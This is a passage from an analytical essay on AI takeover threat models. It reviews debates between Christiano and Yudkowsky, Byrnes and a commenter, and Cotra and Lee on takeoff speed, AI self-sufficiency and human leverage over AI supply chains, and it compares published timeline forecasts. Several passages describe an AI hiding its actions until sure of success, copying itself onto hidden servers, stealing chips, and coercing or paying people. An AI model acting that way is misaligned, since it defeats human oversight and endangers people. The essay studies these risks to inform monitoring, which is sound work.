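Christiano doubted that the first AI to run away from human control would be an extremely fast one. He argued that years before an AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, another would be able to do it in a month, and that one would get there first. By the same reasoning, AI should overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do, rather than when it is already thousands of times faster. He expected companies to be investing trillions of dollars by then and bidding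 up the price of everything that goes into chips, so one project would struggle to pull far ahead of the industry.

Yudkowsky agreed that something weaker would always come first but denied that it had to have much effect. His best example was a nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. The weaker reactor therefore has little effect even though it is almost identical to the stronger one. He thought concealment worked similarly, because an AI that could hide 95% of its actions would wait, while one sure of hiding all of them would strike.

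Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. Progress is steady throughout, but its effects are barely visible until the last year.

Yudkowsky also thought that regulation would keep weaker AI from having much effect on the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little if approval takes years, and he could imagine the world ending before regulators had approved self-driving cars. He asked where an AI revolution could happen if governments blocked most improvements. Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and doubted that every country would block them. This was probably the most important reply in the exchange for physical leverage, since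 suppliers could refuse to sell these goods.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on and mostly failed. Christiano guessed that OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, would start at less than $10 million a year in revenue and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano came away thinking that Yudkowsky expected regulation to stop anyone from making a sudden fortune from AI, even if they could suddenly end the world. Yudkowsky added that the dangerous AI might be the first to cross a threshold like a nuclear reactor's. Christiano called models of AI progress with this kind of threshold "bonkers", and the two still disagreed about whether AI has one.

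AI has since become a very large business without taking over, which fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. Over three years, that rate multiplies revenue by a thousand, while doubling every year multiplies it by eight, so Christiano's guess for Codex looks much too low as a guide to the industry. But Yudkowsky had said that income from coding assistants might jump because they were lightly regulated, so their success is only weak evidence against him. We also can't tell whether a threshold exists from the revenue of AI that is still below it.

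Suppliers can watch their own orders, so they don't have to settle the argument about world output. But they need to know whether the last step before danger requires them to deliver anything. In one scenario Yudkowsky sketched, an AI builds a hidden version of itself elsewhere on the internet and steals processors to run experiments. He offered it as one possibility among many, but it shows how an AI could need more chips without anyone receiving an unusual order.

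### Whether an AI could outlast human industry

The commenter opened the 2025 exchange by claiming that many disagreements about AI risk come down to logistics. A superintelligence might eventually invent machines that don't need long supply chains, but the commenter thought this would take at least a year of real-world experiments, during which the AI would depend on people.

Byrnes doubted that this would protect anyone. He thought a superintelligence could, within days or weeks, earn or steal huge sums, break into nearly every computer system, and hire, trick or threaten people to get them to release new pandemics. If the electric grid then failed, he thought, the AI could rebuild from whatever was left. The commenter replied that the surviving robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months, and that an AI that hadn't first automated the economy might need 300 to 3,000 years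 to recover.

Byrnes proposed a thought experiment to find out what would break. Everyone on Earth suddenly dies. One AI, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, is running on a chip connected to a solar panel, and it controls two robots. The robots can start another copy of the AI each time they scavenge another chip and panel. They can also repair each other and build more robots from spare parts. Byrnes pointed out that solar cells can last 30 years and that chips reportedly last for decades, or longer if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. Students have built robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook, even though the robots have no fingers.

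Making new chips would be much harder, but Byrnes thought the AI could use a simpler supply chain than today's, which people designed to keep costs down. For instance, it could draw circuits with electron beams. Machines that do this are far easier to build than ASML's and can print finer patterns, but they are very slow. No company would fill a square kilometer with them to make up for it, but an AI with no competitors could.

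The commenter answered that the power stations would fail and leave the AI without electricity within two weeks. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel to avoid this problem. Home panels usually shut down along with the grid, but a good engineer could get around that with car batteries and other common parts. The commenter had missed the solar panel assumption and conceded that an AI independent of the grid could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

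Whether "slowly" is fast enough depends on how quickly the robots multiply. If their number doubles every year, two robots become a million in about 19 years, while the scavenged solar cells still work. If each doubling takes two years, reaching a million takes about 38 years. Many of the cells will have failed by then, so the robots will need to have learned to make new ones. Nobody in the exchange estimated the doubling time.

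The concession therefore covers only an AI that can run on things people have already made, without anyone continuing to make or operate anything. Byrnes assumed that a single chip was enough for one humanlike mind, while the commenter expected the first AI capable of transforming the world to need much more, which would also require far more power. A 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so one data-center chip drawing 1,000 watts would need about 14 panels, plus batteries. The 80-terabyte model in Carl Shulman's example, which needs about a thousand chips, would require some 14,000 panels and fast connections between the chips.

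An AI of that size would still depend on a grid that people operate. If it killed them before it could run the power stations itself, it might last only days. It would have to automate the grid first, which would take time and give people a chance to notice. The exchange doesn't settle how long automation would take, or whether an AI that starts out needing a data center could shrink itself enough to run without one.

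The thought experiment also removes everyone who might fight back. It answers the argument that an AI could not survive after killing the people who sustain it, but it doesn't show that two robots and a solar panel could defeat living people who have weapons and a reason to look for the robots.

Near the end, Byrnes asked why an AI couldn't gain power as Stalin did, without superhuman intelligence. The commenter thought a successful AI takeover would look something like that, but pointed out that Stalin had waited a long time and that other people had handled the logistics. So the two agreed that an AI could eventually win, but disagreed about how long it would need. The commenter thought the extra time would make it much more useful to monitor and restrict AI systems inside the companies that run them.

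### How long AI will need people

Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI turns this into something people can forecast. In January 2026, Cotra defined AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power plants, mine quartz, make chips and eventually invent replacements for materials that ran out. This would take enough machines already in place as well as enough intelligence, so people could delay self-sufficiency by keeping power plants under human control.

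Cotra thinks AI might reach this point within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee thinks the chance is less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee found several sources for this gap.

Lee noted that a human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, while dancing is easier for robots than picking something up without crushing it. Cotra suspected that robots' brains were the bigger problem, as they had been for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robot bodies much more useful. She wanted to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, because if someone could, the price could fall with practice. If nobody knows how to make one, it would first take an invention.

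Lee cared even more about repairs. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need fixing after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Six years earlier, he had written about Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which already worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. They were still far from common, and he suspected that maintenance costs were part of the reason.

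Cotra asked whether extrapolation would be justified if factories were doubling their output of good humanoid robots every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing follows fairly predictable curves once it gets going, but thought reliability did not. The arithmetic supports both of them. Companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. Starting from 10,000 and doubling annually, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, which fits Cotra's forecast. They would make about 5 million of those in the tenth year, but if each robot wore out after a week, only about 100,000 would be working at any time that year.

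They also disagreed about the knowledge that factory workers have but seldom write down. Cotra expected companies to train AI on this knowledge, and thought that a sufficiently capable AI could also work out unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and by trial and error, though badly at first. Lee wondered whether automating the workers would actually speed up a chip factory, since most routine tasks there are probably automated already and the remaining work may be repairs that need very specific knowledge. Clara Collier, the moderator, added that AI depends on thousands of components from other industries, where companies may have less reason to automate. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots could do this work without separate training for every job.

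Cotra's forecast also allows for a route that avoids most of these obstacles, in which a superintelligence in a data center directs laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thought it was hard to justify a very low probability for this. Lee accepted that a smart enough AI would probably find something, but thought it might take decades. He compared the problem to building a bird. Engineers have made aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but they are nowhere near making one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Part of the gap between their dates therefore comes from a disagreement about whether thinking can replace experiments, which robot sales figures could not settle.

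Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI, though she would like someone to count them properly. If the number fell to thousands, an AI could much more easily coerce enough of them or find willing helpers. With $50 billion, for example, it could pay 50 million people $1,000 each or 5,000 people $10 million each.

It also matters how skilled those people have to be. Cotra asked about an AI that directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots did everything, but would still take far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions. Some jobs have to be done in a particular place, such as mining ore in Chile. Workers spread across the world are hard for one AI to control, which helps people keep their leverage. But if an AI can teach anyone to do the work, a worker who refuses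 is easier to replace.

Self-sufficiency is the point at which an AI could kill everyone without destroying itself. Cotra warns that AI could take over before then and keep people alive for physical work, so even if self-sufficiency is far off, that alone is no reason to expect people to stay in charge. Lee doubts that people would put up with an AI directing them, and hopes they wouldn't. This disagreement is about power and obedience, so better robotics forecasts would not resolve it.

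### What forecasters expect, and for which event

The most prominent forecasts concern mental work, which AI could be able to do long before it is self-sufficient. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected between April 20 and May 11 from a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times what a human would cost.

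The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

The AI Futures Project expects powerful AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. For both forecasts, they assume that nobody deliberately slows progress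 by much.

These dates have moved quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that replaces a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8). Under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that speedup by November had been less than 4%.

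Because the forecast depends so heavily on one estimate, it could move back just as quickly. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be between about 1.2 and 2.4 times, and at the lower end the evidence would hardly have been a surprise.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | affordable AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | median 2050, if before 2100 |
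| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | same | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | probably 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI automates all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Cotra | AI could sustain and expand itself without people | more likely than not by early 2036 |
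| Lee | same | under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years |

The different definitions explain some of the spread. An AI inside one company could automate research years before a commercial product was good enough to satisfy most of the panel. But definitions alone can't explain a gap of more than 20 years, so these forecasters must also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

Recent results favor the people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In the institute's survey, for example, the median expert expected AI to handle software tasks of up to 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026,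 up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so AI had already made over four fifths of the expected gain. Still, 18 months is a short record for judging forecasts about 2050.

### Why an early date does not mean a sudden takeoff

Takeoff speed is how long the process lasts once it starts, which is a separate question from when it starts. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to take over AI research in 2028 and gain a decisive advantage three years later, while another expects the same handover in 2045 and a decisive advantage three months later. If outsiders need a year and a half to notice, agree on a cutoff and make it effective, they succeed in the first case and fail in the second, even though the handover comes 17 years earlier in the first.

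The AI Futures Project separately models when takeoff starts and how long it lasts. In August it changed its model so that developers have to train a new AI before they can benefit from better algorithms. That made very fast takeoffs less likely, while the group's arrival dates hardly changed. All three forecasters then used their judgment to adjust the model's takeoff results. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both shortened the takeoff, Lifland mainly to allow for AI that also speeds up chip design and production. Brendan Halstead shortened it too, by capping its length in many of the simulations, but in a quarter of them he also set a minimum of six months, in case some steps have to happen one after another however capable the AI is.

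Slower AI progress could both delay a takeoff and lengthen it. *AI 2027* described a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, 12 months of progress would take about 18 months, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. These dates assume that progress stays slower by the same proportion. If AI research sped up sharply after automation, the takeoff could start late and still be short.

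METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, in several hypothetical situations. These questions are closer to the disagreement over leverage than questions about when advanced AI will arrive, but 18 people are too few to represent the wider field.

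The interval that matters most for physical leverage is between the first AI able to overpower people and the first that no longer needs them. If AI could do all white-collar work by the start of 2028, Cotra's forecast would leave at most about eight years before AI was more likely than not to be self-sufficient, while Lee's median would leave almost 50. These estimates are crude because neither forecaster assumed AI would reach that level by 2028, and if it did, both dates would probably move forward. The interval could be even shorter if AI reached that level only in 2050, because robots might already be running many of the mines, power plants and chip factories, and people would have little left to withhold.
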